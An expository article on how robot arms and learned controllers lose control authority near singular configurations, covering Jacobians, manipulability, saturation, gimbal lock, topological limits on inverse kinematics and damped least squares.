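# Loss of control authority in robots and vehicles run by learned controllers

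## Singular configurations and control authority

Control authority is the range of motion or force that a controller can produce in each direction from the machine's present state. A parked car has control authority forwards and backwards but none sideways. A robot arm usually has some in every direction, but in postures called singular configurations, its hand cannot move in some direction however fast the joints turn. Close to such a posture, the hand can still move in that direction, but even a slow hand movement can require very high joint speeds. Vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft lose control authority in related ways.

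Roboticists have long known this. The archive Robogaku lists papers from 1984 in which Tsuneo Yoshikawa proposed a measure, still in use, of how freely an arm can move from a given posture. For decades engineers wrote the control law by hand, and it contained an explicit calculation that anyone could inspect to find where it broke down. Many robots now run on learned controllers, usually neural networks trained on demonstrations or by trial and error, but the geometry of the arm is the same with either kind of controller.

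### A two-link arm

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by joints, each of which usually turns about one axis. The end effector, or hand, is the gripper, welding gun or other tool at the far end. Forward kinematics, which is easy, means calculating the hand's position from the joint angles. Most of the difficulties arise in inverse kinematics, which means calculating the joint positions or speeds that produce a desired hand position or velocity.

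The smallest arm that shows the trouble lies flat on a table and has two links, each 1 m long, with one motor at the shoulder and one at the elbow. Tedrake (2020), in *Robotic Manipulation*, the notes for a course at MIT, works through just such an arm. Call the shoulder angle *a* and the elbow angle *q*, with *q* = 0 when the arm is straight. The distance from shoulder to hand is then

r = 2 cos(q/2)

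and inverse kinematics means solving this for the elbow: q = ±2 arccos(r/2). There are two answers, one with the elbow bent to the left and one with it bent to the right. At r = 2 m they merge into one, and beyond 2 m there are none.

For velocities the tool is the Jacobian, the matrix that turns joint speeds into end-effector velocity at a given posture. Write *v* for the hand's velocity and *ω* for the list of joint speeds, and the relation is v = J ω. For this arm

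```
J = [ −sin a − sin(a+q)    −sin(a+q) ]
    [  cos a + cos(a+q)     cos(a+q) ]
```

Each column of the Jacobian is the hand's velocity when one joint turns at 1 rad/s and the other stays still. *Introduction to Inverse Kinematics with Jacobian Transpose, Pseudoinverse and Damped Least Squares* (Buss, 2009) gives the column for any rotating joint as the cross product of the joint's axis with the vector from the joint to the hand. In the flat arm, each joint therefore moves the hand at right angles to the line between that joint and the hand. When the elbow is bent, the lines from the shoulder and the elbow point in different directions, so some combination of joint speeds gives any hand velocity in the plane. When the arm is straight, the two lines coincide, so both joints move the hand sideways and no combination of their speeds moves it outward.

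A configuration is singular when the Jacobian J loses rank, meaning that its columns span fewer directions than usual. The same definition appears in a draft vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025). For this arm, the determinant of J is sin q, which is zero when the arm is straight.

Now tell the hand to move outward at a steady 0.1 m/s. Differentiating r = 2 cos(q/2) shows that the elbow has to turn at

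0.1 / sin(q/2) rad/s

while the shoulder turns the other way at half that speed, to keep the hand on its line. With the elbow at 90 degrees this is a lazy 0.14 rad/s. At 10 degrees it is 1.15, at 1 degree 11.5, and at 0.1 degrees 115 rad/s, or about 1,100 revolutions per minute, all for a hand that is supposed to creep along at 10 cm per second.

An elbow at 10 degrees still looks bent, but the hand has only 7.6 mm left to go. At 1 degree it has less than a tenth of a millimetre. So for this arm the extreme speeds belong to a very thin rim at the edge of its reach. (Other kinds of singular configuration are not so considerate.)

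### Measuring how close an arm is

Rank shows only whether the arm is exactly at a singularity, so it is a poor warning. A real arm with noisy joint sensors almost never sits at exactly q = 0, and control suffers before it gets there. A graded measure of how close the arm is to the singularity is more useful.

All combinations of the two joint speeds with an overall size of 1 rad/s form a circle in the space of joint speeds. The Jacobian J maps this circle to an ellipse of hand velocities. As the elbow straightens, the ellipse gets longer sideways and thinner along the arm, until it collapses to a line segment at q = 0; Northwestern University's *5.4. Manipulability* shows this for a two-link arm. The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values of J. Each is the hand speed per unit of joint speed along one principal direction, and the smallest is zero at a singular configuration.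 They are the diagonal entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of D in the factorisation J = U D Vᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect.

Two summary numbers follow. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest,

κ = σ_max / σ_min

and it grows without bound near a singular configuration. Manipulability, Yoshikawa's measure, is the product of the singular values,

m = √det(J Jᵀ)

which falls to zero there. For the two-link arm it is simply the size of sin q.

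| Elbow angle | Elbow speed for 0.1 m/s outward | Smallest singular value (m/s per rad/s) | Condition number | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.14 rad/s | 0.62 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 10° | 1.15 rad/s | 0.078 | 29 | 0.17 |
| 1° | 11.5 rad/s | 0.0078 | 286 | 0.017 |
| 0.1° | 115 rad/s | 0.00078 | 2,865 | 0.0017 |

The two summaries can disagree. Shrink both links to 1 cm and the condition number at 90 degrees is still 2.6, since the ellipse has the same shape, but manipulability drops ten-thousandfold because the whole ellipse is tiny. For this reason Haviland and Corke (2022), in *Manipulator Differential Kinematics*, warn against comparing such scores between different robots. They also point out a nuisance with full six-dimensional Jacobians, in which three rows are in metres per second and three in radians per second: a singular value of the whole matrix mixes the units, and the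 answer depends on whether one measures the arm in metres or millimetres. Their advice is to use only the translational rows or only the rotational ones. (A reader who compares sources should also know that Northwestern University keeps the name "condition number" for the square of κ, because its lecture works with the matrix J Jᵀ.)

The hand can exert the most force in the direction in which it moves slowest, because the ellipse of forces it can exert has the same axes as the velocity ellipse but reciprocal lengths. With the elbow at 1 degree, the elbow motor needs only 0.87 N·m to resist a 100 N push along the arm, because the links carry nearly all the load, as a person's legs do when the knees are locked.

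### From hand command to joint command

To control the hand, a program has to run v = J ω backwards. If J is square and has full rank, ω = J⁻¹v does it. Many arms have more joints than they strictly need, though. The KUKA iiwa in Tedrake's course has seven, against six dimensions of hand motion (three of translation and three of rotation), so its Jacobian is 6 by 7 and has no ordinary inverse. The usual substitute is the pseudoinverse,

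J⁺ = Jᵀ(J Jᵀ)⁻¹

or, in a form that also covers matrices without full rank, the sum of (1/σᵢ) vᵢuᵢᵀ over the nonzero singular values, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of U and V. It returns the exact inverse when one exists. When many joint speeds would do the job, it picks the smallest; when none would, it comes as near to the wanted hand velocity as possible.

Each term in the pseudoinverse's sum contains the factor 1/σᵢ, so the term for the smallest singular value grows without bound as that value approaches zero. Exactly at a singular configuration, the sum omits the zero singular value. As Buss notes, the pseudoinverse then produces no motion in the impossible direction and behaves well. For the two-link arm, the commanded elbow speed is 115 rad/s at 0.1 degrees and zero at 0 degrees. A controller can't rely on this behavior, because rounding errors alone determine which side of the jump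 the arm is on. The standard remedy, damped least squares, keeps joint speeds bounded at the expense of some tracking error.

The lost direction of motion is physical, not just a product of bad arithmetic. Tedrake illustrates this with a motion of the same two-link arm in which the shoulder turns at a constant 1 rad/s and the elbow at a constant 2 rad/s the other way. The arm unfolds, passes through the straight posture and folds up again with the elbow on the other side, while the hand slides out to 2 m, stops for an instant and slides back. When the arm is straight, the hand cannot have any velocity along the arm, inward or outward. It can still have an acceleration in that direction (2 m/s² inward in this case), which is how it moves back inward.

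As an arm approaches a singular configuration, its commanded joint speeds grow without bound only if the hand must keep a steady speed in a direction in which it is about to lose the ability to move. The arm's actual joint speeds remain finite.

### What a real motor does with the command

If both joints of the two-link arm have a top speed of 3 rad/s, the elbow reaches that limit at a bend of about 3.8 degrees, when the hand is 1.1 mm short of full stretch. From there on the elbow is in saturation, the state of an actuator or tyre that is already at its maximum output, and what the arm does next depends on the software.

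A naive design clips each joint's speed separately. At an elbow angle of 1 degree, the controller commands 11.5 rad/s from the elbow and 5.7 rad/s in the opposite direction from the shoulder, but both are clipped to 3 rad/s. This removes the 2-to-1 ratio that kept the hand on its line, so the hand moves outward at 0.026 m/s and sideways at 3 m/s, thirty times the commanded speed. Even if the next command, 10 milliseconds later, corrected the motion, the hand would already be 3 cm off its path. Tedrake expects the iiwa to clip joint by joint in the mode the course uses, and warns that the hand could go wildly off course.

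Slowing both joints in the same proportion is much better, because the hand stays on its line and only slows to 0.026 m/s. According to Robohub's *3 types of robot singularities and how to avoid them* (2016), older industrial robots stopped with an error message when a joint command exceeded its limit, while newer ones slow the tool tip and keep moving. The slowdown still ruins a paint job, which needs constant speed, but the robot does not get stuck.

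Stopping with a fault is the safest of these outcomes for bystanders, but the cause can be hard to diagnose. Hayes, Husty and Zsombor-Murray (2002) wrote *Singular Configurations of Wrist-Partitioned 6R Serial Robots*, a geometric guide, because operators were baffled when robots stopped abruptly and operating manuals said little or nothing about the cause. Manuals have improved since then. For example, Universal Robots' guidance page *Singularity* tells users that an arm can stop or make very sudden, fast movements when entering or leaving a singular configuration, and advises them to limit the elbow's speed and acceleration.

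According to ANSI's *Robot Singularity (Not the Type You’re Thinking of)*, the 2012 American standard for industrial robots has a requirement for when a person is guiding the arm by hand or driving it in a slow manual mode. The controller must stop the arm and give a warning before it passes through a singular configuration in coordinated motion, unless the arm can pass through without hazardous movement. The 2025 edition of the international standard (ISO, 2025) has one clause on singularity in its requirements for controls and another in those for the instruction handbook.

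### Elbow, shoulder and wrist

Most industrial arms have six joints in an arrangement that goes back to the PUMA robot of 1978. Joints 1 to 3 position the wrist. Joints 4 to 6 orient the tool, and their axes meet at a single point, the wrist centre. Turning these joints does not move the wrist centre, which puts a 3-by-3 block of zeros into the 6-by-6 Jacobian. Hayes and colleagues use that block to split the determinant into factors, three of which can be zero. Every singular configuration of such an arm is therefore an elbow, shoulder or wrist singularity, or a combination.

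The elbow singularity is the same kind as the two-link arm's. It occurs when the wrist centre lies in the plane through the axes of joints 2 and 3 or, in practice, when the arm is fully stretched. These postures put the arm at the outer edge of its workspace, the set of places it can reach. An operator can anticipate and avoid them by keeping work away from that edge.

On the KUKA arm that Hayes and colleagues analyse, a shoulder singularity occurs when the wrist centre lies on the vertical axis of joint 1, directly above the base. On arms with a sideways offset at the shoulder, the singular positions form a cylinder around that axis. At a shoulder singularity, the hand cannot move parallel to the axis of joint 2. If a program calls for a straight line through such a point with the arm keeping its general posture, joint 1 must turn 180 degrees while the hand stands still, as Bonev describes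 in *What are Singularities in a Six-Axis Robot Arm?*. Anyone watching the hand to judge whether it is safe to stand nearby could miss the danger from the rest of the arm.

Wrist singularities are the most common kind. They occur when the axes of joints 4 and 6 line up, usually because joint 5 is at zero. Both joints then turn the tool about the same axis, so turning one forwards and the other backwards by the same angle does not move the tool. In an example from Bonev, a hand that crosses such a point along a straight line has to pause while joints 4 and 6 each turn 90 degrees in opposite directions. The condition depends only on the wrist angles, so it can arise wherever the wrist centre is. Hayes and colleagues call it a "discomforting fact" that the entire reachable workspace is potentially wrist singular.

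Whether a singularity lies at the edge of the workspace or inside it matters more than which joint it is named after. At the edge, the arm cannot move outward because it has reached its limit. *Control Architecture and Design for a Multi-robotic Visual Servoing System* (2025) contrasts this with interior singularities, which come from the way the joints line up and are unrelated to reach. The hand may be in open space, with reachable points on all sides, and still be unable to start moving straight towards some of them. Keeping the arm away from the edge of the workspace does not prevent these singularities. *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics* (2026) considers complete avoidance often unrealistic because many useful tasks take the arm near singular regions.

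An arm may also pass through an interior singularity when it changes posture. A typical six-joint arm can hold its tool in a given position and orientation in up to eight ways (elbow up or down, wrist flipped or not, arm facing forwards or backwards), and Bonev points out that changing from one to another means going through a singular configuration. If a wanted tool position makes the wrist singular in one posture, another posture may reach the same position safely. But if the wrist centre is on the axis of joint 1, every posture that reaches the point is singular.

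Arms with other layouts become singular under different conditions. On most six-joint collaborative robots, which are designed to work near people, the last three axes do not meet at a point, and some popular models have no known geometric description of their singular configurations. A seventh joint makes singular configurations easier to avoid but does not eliminate them, and the seven-joint iiwa still becomes singular when it is nearly straight.

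### Three ways to lose control authority

A singular configuration reduces control authority through geometry. It depends only on the arm's posture, so a program that knows the joint angles can calculate it in advance, and stronger motors do not remove it. Under the 3 rad/s limit, the two-link arm can move its hand outward at up to 3 sin(q/2) m/s, which is 2.1 m/s at 90 degrees, 0.26 m/s at 10 degrees and 0.026 m/s at 1 degree. At full stretch, the same arm can still move its hand sideways at 6 m/s using the shoulder alone, which is dangerously fast.

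*Saturation* is a loss of control authority that occurs when the hardware is already working at its limit. A tyre that is using all its grip to brake has none left for steering, and a drone with a rotor at full power cannot get more lift from that rotor. The loss comes from the effort demanded rather than the mechanism's position, so a weaker command would restore some margin, and stronger hardware does help.

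Machines that move by pushing against the ground lose control authority when they lose contact with it. A legged robot in mid-leap can turn its body somewhat by moving its legs, but it cannot change the path of its centre of mass until it lands. This can happen even when its joints are far from a singular configuration and its motors are nearly idle.

These losses often occur together, as when near-singular geometry drives the elbow motor into saturation, but distinguishing them is useful because a warning for one can miss another. The Jacobian's singular values don't measure how hard a motor is working or whether a foot is on the floor. They can even miss a loss in an arm bolted to a bench. The second part of Haviland and Corke's tutorial, also titled *Manipulator Differential Kinematics* (2022), notes that an arm loses freedom when a joint reaches its end stop, and the rank of the Jacobian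 need not change when that happens.

Human loss of control over AI systems is a separate topic, as is the "technological singularity," which ANSI distinguishes from singularities in robotics.

### Singularities that lie only in the coordinates

Some singularities come from the mathematical description of a machine rather than from the machine itself. Orientation is commonly described with three Euler angles, such as roll, pitch and yaw. When the pitch is 90 degrees, roll and yaw turn the object about the same line, so only their combination has a meaning. This is called gimbal lock. Near it, the yaw rate can become very large, because calculating it from the object's turning rate involves dividing by the cosine of the pitch, which is close to zero. An aircraft with its nose 89 degrees up that turns at only 0.1 rad/s can have a yaw angle that changes at 5.7 rad/s.

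Every three-number description of orientation has a singularity like this, but a description with four numbers can avoid it. Tedrake names the unit quaternion as the most common choice. A change of coordinates does not help the straight two-link arm, because the arm physically cannot reach any farther.

Gimbal lock can be a physical limit as well as an artifact of coordinates. Bonev describes a positioning stage with three stacked rotation axes. When the outermost and innermost axes line up, the stage cannot rotate its tool about one direction, whatever coordinates the programmer uses. The mathematics is the same as for Euler angles, but here a motor sets each angle. A singularity that exists only in the coordinates can also cause harm, because a controller that relies on the calculated yaw rate may react violently to a motion that is not happening.

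### Policies and action spaces

In robot learning, a policy is a learned function from observations, such as camera images and joint angles, to actions. It produces a new action many times a second. Its action space is the quantity it outputs, which can be a motion of the end effector, target joint angles, or motor torques.

A policy that outputs hand motions needs another component to convert them into joint commands. This is generally the same inverse kinematics as before, so an untrained part of the system still divides by sin(q/2). A policy that outputs joint targets avoids the division. Bonev suggests a simple test that shows the difference on an ordinary industrial arm with no learning involved. If an operator moves the arm joint by joint, it stops only at joint limits and collisions. If the operator instead commands the direction in which the hand should move, the arm will often stop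 and fail to move in some directions, even when it seems far from the edge of its workspace.

Using joint targets avoids the runaway calculation, but the hand still cannot move in the lost direction. Commanding torques does not avoid the geometric problem either. Near full stretch, a small elbow torque can hold a heavy load, so a small error in that torque causes a large error in the force at the hand. With the elbow at 1 degree and the hand against a wall, an error of 1 N·m in the elbow torque changes the force on the wall by about 115 N.

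## What mathematics says any controller must give up

No choice of action space restores the lost direction, because the mechanism determines the Jacobian J. The link lengths and joint axes fix where the hand is in each posture, and J is the derivative of the hand's position with respect to the joint angles. Software can choose the joint speeds ω, but it can't change how J depends on posture.

In *Numerical Filtering for the Operation of Robotic Manipulators through Kinematically Singular Configurations*, which concerns hand-written controllers, Maciejewski and Klein (1988) attributed the difficulty of controlling a manipulator near a singular configuration to the relation between hand space and joint space. The difficulty therefore arises however the control problem is written. *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics* extends this point to learning, because a network trained to give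 joint angles for a hand target must approximate a map that is ill-conditioned near a singular configuration.

That leaves the mechanism. Perhaps a cleverer arm, with more joints, would have no singular configurations at all.

### Why extra joints do not remove every singular configuration

If an arm has *n* joints that can each turn a full circle, its postures form an *n*-dimensional torus, with one circle per joint. Forward kinematics maps this torus to the orientations of the hand. *Redundancy parameterization and inverse kinematics of 7-DOF revolute manipulators* (Elias and Wen, 2023) reports that the mathematician Daniel Gottlieb used topology in 1986 to show that every smooth map of this kind has singular points, however large *n* is. *A Topologist's View of Kinematic Maps and Manipulation Complexity* (Pavešić, 2017) proves the same for devices that only point in a direction and for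 arms that control the full pose of the hand.

For orientation, an argument that goes back to the roboticist John Hollerbach also shows that every arm can reach a posture in which the hand cannot turn about some line. The hand's turning rate is the sum of the joint axes, each multiplied by its joint's speed. If all the axes are parallel to one plane, so is any such sum, and the hand cannot turn about the line perpendicular to that plane. The first two axes are always parallel to some plane. Turning joint 2 can bring the third axis parallel to that plane, turning joint 3 can then do the same for the fourth, and so on to the end of the arm. This works for any number of joints, so adding joints does not eliminate these postures.

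Extra joints make gimbal lock easier to avoid. Gottlieb (1988), in *Topology and the robot arm*, showed that the set of postures with gimbal lock is always two-dimensional, because only the first and last joints can turn freely without leaving it. The postures of a three-joint wrist fill a three-dimensional space, which a two-dimensional surface can divide as a wall divides a room. A seven-joint arm has a seven-dimensional space of postures, so it can steer around a two-dimensional set. *Theoretical three-and four-axis gimbal robot wrists* reports that a three-axis wrist needs excessive joint speeds near gimbal lock, whereas a four-axis gimbal can make every rotation at acceptable speeds.

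For the full pose of the hand, the singular configurations of a six-joint arm again form walls, because they satisfy a single equation, det J = 0. Leu and Pai, in *Genericity and Singularities of Robot Manipulators*, study "generic" arms, whose singular configurations form smooth surfaces of predictable dimension. In a generic arm with seven joints, these surfaces have too few dimensions to form walls. But popular arms are often not generic. The KUKA iiwa is singular whenever its elbow is straight, whatever its other six joints are doing, so it still has a wall.

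When the task is to control orientation, another of Gottlieb's theorems, which Pavešić also proves, rules out a whole class of schemes that link the joints to keep the arm in non-singular postures. If a scheme confines the arm to any closed surface of such postures (closed like a sphere, with no edge), the constraint itself creates new singular points.

These theorems assume that the joints turn full circle and that the hand must reach every direction or orientation. Real joints have end stops, which give the space of postures a boundary, and many jobs need only a small range of orientations. Pavešić gives the example of the SCARA, an assembly arm with a doughnut-shaped workspace, for which a continuous inverse is easy to write down. An arm that only picks parts out of one bin may also never need a singular configuration, but the theorems apply fully to general-purpose arms.

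### Jumping or drifting

Gottlieb's other result concerns the inverse. Suppose a formula gives the pan and tilt angles a camera needs to look in any direction. As the camera follows a target once around the horizon, its pan joint makes one full turn. If the formula never jumps, the pan joint must also make one full turn for every higher circle, because the number of turns is a whole number and cannot change gradually. But at the zenith the circle shrinks to a point, where the formula gives a single pan angle and no turn, so the formula must jump somewhere.

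In a real camera, the jump becomes a speed problem because the pan joint has to turn faster the closer a target passes to the zenith. The same arithmetic applies to the yaw angle near gimbal lock.

Gottlieb proved that the jump is unavoidable for any number of rotating joints if the formula has to cover all directions or all orientations. *Complexity of the forward kinematic map* (2017) finds that common joint arrangements, including six-joint ones, need at least four separate continuous rules to cover every combination of starting posture and target. For arms with spare joints, Hauser's *Continuous Pseudoinversion of a Multivariate Function* (2016) computes an inverse that is continuous where possible and keeps the boundary where it jumps as small as possible.

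A controller can avoid the jump by starting from the arm's present posture and following the hand's path in small steps, rather than looking up joint angles for each hand pose. According to Elias and Wen, such a tracker can follow a given path while avoiding singularities. However, in 1988 Baker and Wampler proved that a tracker is repeatable, meaning that it returns the joints to their starting angles after every closed hand path, only if it is equivalent to an inverse function. Since no continuous inverse function covers all orientations, no tracker that covers them all can be repeatable everywhere. Pavešić reports that even some arbitrarily short loops fail to return the joints to their starting angles, so the hand can trace a tiny circle and come back while the elbow ends up somewhere else.

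Elias and Wen call this drift unacceptable in any industrial or mission-critical setting. Their remedy for seven-joint arms is to specify the elbow's position as well as the hand's, through the angle of the elbow about the line from shoulder to wrist. But this angle needs a reference direction for every position of the wrist on a sphere around the shoulder, and the hairy ball theorem states that nobody can comb the hair on a sphere flat without leaving a crown. At the crown the angle has no meaning, and near it the elbow may swing dangerously fast even when the arm itself is far from singular. The usual definition has two crowns, on opposite sides of the sphere. Elias and Wen prove that at least one must exist for any choice of parameter on an arm with a large enough workspace, then merge the two into one and point it at the arm's own base, where the wrist cannot go. (This is about as good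 as an engineering response to an impossibility theorem gets.)

The same choice applies to learned policies. A network whose only input is the hand target is an attempted inverse function. A network that also receives the current joint angles is a tracker. These theorems do not force a tracker to jump, but nothing guarantees that the arm's elbow will be in the same place each time the arm repeats a motion.

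### A speed limit that no software can raise

Let *u* be the direction in which the hand moves least easily and σ the smallest singular value. For any joint speeds ω whatever,

|u · v| = |u · Jω| ≤ σ|ω|

because *u*ᵀJ is a vector of length σ. If the motors cap the overall joint speed |ω| at Ω, the hand's speed along *u* can never exceed σΩ. A task that demands a higher speed *s* in that direction goes short by at least s − σΩ, and at the singular configuration itself, where σ is zero, it goes short by all of *s*.

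The derivation applies to any source of ω, including a matrix inverse, a neural network and a person with a joystick. Each has to keep to the path and fall behind schedule, keep to the schedule and leave the path, or stop. In damped least squares, an engineer sets the compromise with an explicit number, whereas in a learned policy it results from training, possibly without anyone having chosen it.

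The delay caused by the compromise varies a lot. In the two-link arm, with each joint limited to 3 rad/s and the hand meant to move outward at 0.1 m/s, the elbow saturates 1.1 mm short of full stretch. Covering that last millimetre takes 22 ms instead of 11 ms, a delay that would matter in hardly any task. An interior singularity causes a much longer delay. When a hand on a straight line has to wait for joints 4 and 6 to turn 90 degrees each, the wait at 3 rad/s is 0.52 seconds, in which time a paint gun at 0.1 m/s should have covered 5 cm. A 180-degree turn of joint 1 at a shoulder singularity takes twice as long.

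The limit applies only to motion with a component along *u*, the lost direction. Maciejewski and Klein point out that if the commanded motion has no such component, there is no physical reason for any error in the other directions.

A controller can deliberately give up control of timing when the shape of the path matters more. *Tracking Manipulator Trajectories With Ordinary Singularities* (1995) builds on a method that solves for the hand's progress along its path together with the joint angles. This is mathematically the same as adding a virtual link to the arm. An arm with no spare joint gains a virtual one, which it can use to slow down at the right moment.

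### Crossing a singular configuration

A car has no control authority sideways, but a driver can still park it in a gap at the kerb by combining steering with driving forward and backward. A machine that cannot move in some direction at a given instant may still be able to reach a place in that direction, and control theorists call this ability controllability. The rank of the Jacobian determines only whether the machine can move in that direction at that instant.

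*Preliminary Results on Controllability of Serial Robot-Manipulators in Singular Configurations* (Mamunuzzaman and Mareczek, 2023) analyzes an arm that moves in a plane, with three joints and three links of equal length, and controls the position and orientation of its hand. The arm is singular when its middle joint is straight or completely folded.

In the folded posture, the second link lies back along the first, so joint 3 sits on top of joint 1. The middle joint can then move joint 3 only at right angles to the folded links, and joint 1 cannot move it at all. But if joint 1 turns one way and joint 3 turns back by the same amount, the folded links rotate together while the tool stays still. This changes the direction in which joint 3 can move, so the arm can first rotate the folded links to a suitable angle and then leave the posture in any direction. At 3 rad/s, a quarter turn takes about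 half a second.

In the straight posture, however, the arm cannot reorient itself while keeping the hand still, because the joint speeds that leave the hand still at that instant move it immediately afterward. The arm can pass through the posture, as the two-link arm does when it unfolds and folds up on the other side, but only along some paths.

The folded posture is locally controllable, but not in an arbitrarily short time, because the arm cannot skip the preparation. This contradicts the common belief that a singular configuration permanently locks some directions. Mamunuzzaman and Mareczek prove the result for one planar arm and are confident, but do not prove, that many interior singularities of other arms behave the same way. Elias and Wen's classification for seven-joint arms gives some support. At interior singularities, the arm gains an extra continuous motion that leaves the hand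 still, while at boundary singularities any extra motion is only instantaneous.

The folded posture poses a particular problem for a learned controller. The right move is a half-second motion that brings the hand no closer to its target, and a policy that scores each action by immediate progress gives that motion no credit.

### Averaging two correct answers

Place a target 1.414 m from the shoulder of the two-link arm, straight ahead. There are two ways to reach it: elbow at +90 degrees with the shoulder at −45, or elbow at −90 with the shoulder at +45. Suppose that the training data contain both equally often, and that a network learns to predict joint angles from the target by minimising squared error. If it outputs *y* degrees for the elbow, its average error is

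½(y − 90)² + ½(y + 90)² = y² + 8100

which is smallest at *y* = 0. The same holds for the shoulder. The network therefore outputs the straight arm, which reaches 2 m and misses the target by 0.586 m. It has also sent the arm to a singular configuration for the sake of a target that neither correct answer finds difficult.

More data of the same kind only makes the network converge more reliably on the wrong answer. An uneven mixture helps a little. With 70% of the examples at +90 degrees, the network outputs 36 degrees and the arm misses by 0.488 m. The problem disappears when all the examples are on one side, so many early learning systems restricted the arm to one family of solutions.

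The error occurs because the network averages two answers, and the singular output is a result of that averaging. With balanced data, the network commands a straight arm for every target straight ahead, so it misses by 1.5 m when the target is 0.5 m away and by 1 cm when it is 1.99 m away. At the singular configuration the two answers are the same, so averaging them does no harm.

Averaging is also harmless if the network receives the current posture as input and outputs a rate of change. Suppose ω₁ and ω₂ are two lists of joint speeds that both give the desired hand velocity *v* at the same posture. Then J(ω₁ + ω₂)/2 = v, so their average works too. *Learning Operational Space Control*, by Peters and Schaal, makes this argument for motor torques and hand accelerations, where the network also needs the joint speeds as input. They use it to train many small linear controllers, each valid only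 near one combination of position and velocity. But they found that neighbouring controllers may learn different solutions unless training gives them all the same preference among solutions.

Another option is to learn the solutions separately. In *Global Regularization of Inverse Kinematics for Redundant Manipulators*, DeMers and Kreutz-Delgado sorted sampled postures of a three-link arm into clusters that put the hand at the same place, so that a separate inverse could be learned for each cluster. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of joints.

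Generative models do something similar without explicit sorting. They learn the whole distribution of answers and draw one at random, so on the two-link arm they should return roughly +90 or roughly −90 and almost never zero. Rogel Garcia, Kyaw and Kelly (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics*, using a simulated six-joint UR5, whose answers for a fixed hand pose are isolated points. Diffusion models turn random noise into an answer in steps. The researchers took pairs of valid postures, converted each posture to its partly noised code, and decoded points along the straight line between the two codes. The decoded postures all kept the hand close to its target. Where the two answers lay on separate branches, the joint angles switched sharply from one to the other instead of passing through the invalid postures in between.

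That is the right behaviour for a solver, but a physical elbow cannot switch sharply. To get from +90 to −90 degrees, it has to pass through the straight or the fully folded posture, both of which are singular. At 3 rad/s, this takes about a second. A policy that draws a new answer at every time step could call for this switch at any moment unless something ties each draw to the last. The experiment also does not show what happens near a singular configuration. Rogel Garcia and colleagues leave that to future work because their analysis assumes that the set of answers has a fixed dimension.

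### Bounded, and therefore wrong somewhere

A function has a finite Lipschitz constant *L* if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input. Ordinary neural networks have one over any bounded range of inputs. The true inverse of the two-link arm does not, because the elbow angle *q* changes with distance at a rate of 1/sin(*q*/2) radians per metre, which grows without limit as the arm straightens.

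The correct elbow angles for targets at 2 m and 1.99 m are 0 and 0.2 rad. The outputs of a network with *L* = 10 rad/m can differ by at most 0.1 rad between these targets, so the network must be wrong by at least 0.05 rad, or about 3 degrees, at one of them. Training cannot reduce this minimum error while *L* stays at 10 rad/m.

The effect of that 3-degree elbow error on the hand depends on the shoulder. If the shoulder's error compensates exactly, the hand misses by less than 5 mm, because the elbow hardly affects the reach when the arm is nearly straight. If only the elbow is off, the hand ends up 5 cm to the side.

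In exchange, the speeds stay bounded. When the target moves at 0.1 m/s, this network's elbow output can change by at most 1 rad/s, whereas the exact inverse requires 115 rad/s at a bend of 0.1 degrees. The network thus behaves somewhat like a damped inverse, though nobody tuned the damping. The bound can still be high, since a network with *L* = 1,150 rad/m may command the full 115 rad/s.

*LOInK* (2026) deliberately builds in the bound by learning an invertible map with Lipschitz limits in both directions, which guarantees that smoothly varying hand targets give smoothly varying joint angles. Because of these limits, the map cannot exactly match the arm around a singular configuration, where the true inverse has no such limit. The method also assumes that all the solutions form one connected set. Where they do not, the paper suggests learning a separate map for each connected piece.

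Suppose a network receives only the direction in which a jointed device should point, and outputs joint angles that vary continuously with that direction. If it must handle every direction, there is at least one target for which the device points exactly backwards, however long the network is trained. As the target ranges over the whole sphere, a continuous output cannot wind around any joint's circle, so it can be shrunk continuously to a single posture. If the device never pointed exactly opposite to its target, each pointing direction could also be moved continuously along the shortest arc to the correct one. Together these two steps would shrink a sphere to a point within its own surface, which is impossible. Random sampling, a memory of the present posture or a restricted range of targets each removes a premise of this argument, and practical systems usually have at least one of them.

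### What geometry leaves open

None of these results shows how often a deployed policy comes near a singular configuration. The arm's geometry determines which postures are singular, but how often the arm gets near them depends on the task and has to be measured on real work. If a two-link arm counts as near-singular when its elbow is within 10 degrees of straight, then it is near-singular 5.6% of the time when elbow angles are uniformly random, but only 0.76% of the time when targets are spread evenly over the area the hand can reach. A robot that stocks a shelf at the limit of its reach could be near-singular for most of its shift, while one trained by operators who instinctively keep the elbow bent might almost never be.

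## Classical singularity-robust control and its tests

Near a singular configuration, every controller has to fall behind schedule, leave the path or stop. In hand-written control an explicit formula makes that choice, and most of the formulas differ from the pseudoinverse in a single factor. The principal directions of the Jacobian split the commanded hand velocity *v* into components uᵢ · v, and the controller turns each component into joint speeds with a gain *g*:

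ω = Σ g(σᵢ) (uᵢ · v) vᵢ

For the pseudoinverse, g(σ) = 1/σ. Two numbers describe a method at any singular value σ. The gain g(σ) is the joint speed required per unit of commanded hand speed, and σ g(σ) is the fraction of the commanded speed that the hand achieves in the corresponding direction.

The best-known method dates from 1986, and researchers are still proposing alternatives. Guptasarma, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *J-PARSE*, revised theirs in April 2026.

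### Damped least squares

Two papers of 1986 proposed the same remedy independently. One was *Inverse Kinematic Solutions With Singularity Robustness for Robot Manipulator Control*, by Nakamura and Hanafusa, who illustrated it with simulations. The other was Wampler's *Manipulator Inverse Kinematic Solutions Based on Vector Formulations and Damped Least-Squares Methods*. The pseudoinverse asks only for the smallest tracking error. Damped least squares also puts a price on joint speed, and minimises

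|v − Jω|² + λ²|ω|²

where the damping factor λ sets the price. Setting the derivative to zero gives (JᵀJ + λ²I) ω = Jᵀv, and the added term λ²I makes the matrix on the left invertible in every posture, singular ones included. Along a single principal direction with commanded speed *c*, the task is to choose the joint speed *x* that minimises (c − σx)² + λ²x². The answer is x = g(σ)c, with

g(σ) = σ / (σ² + λ²)

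When σ is much larger than λ, the gain is almost 1/σ. As σ goes to zero, the gain also goes to zero, roughly as σ/λ², which removes the sudden jump in the pseudoinverse. Colomé and Torras point out in *Closed-Loop Inverse Kinematics for Redundant Robots* that the gain peaks at 1/(2λ), when σ = λ. With λ = 0.1, the required joint speed is therefore at most 5 rad/s per m/s of commanded speed in any posture.

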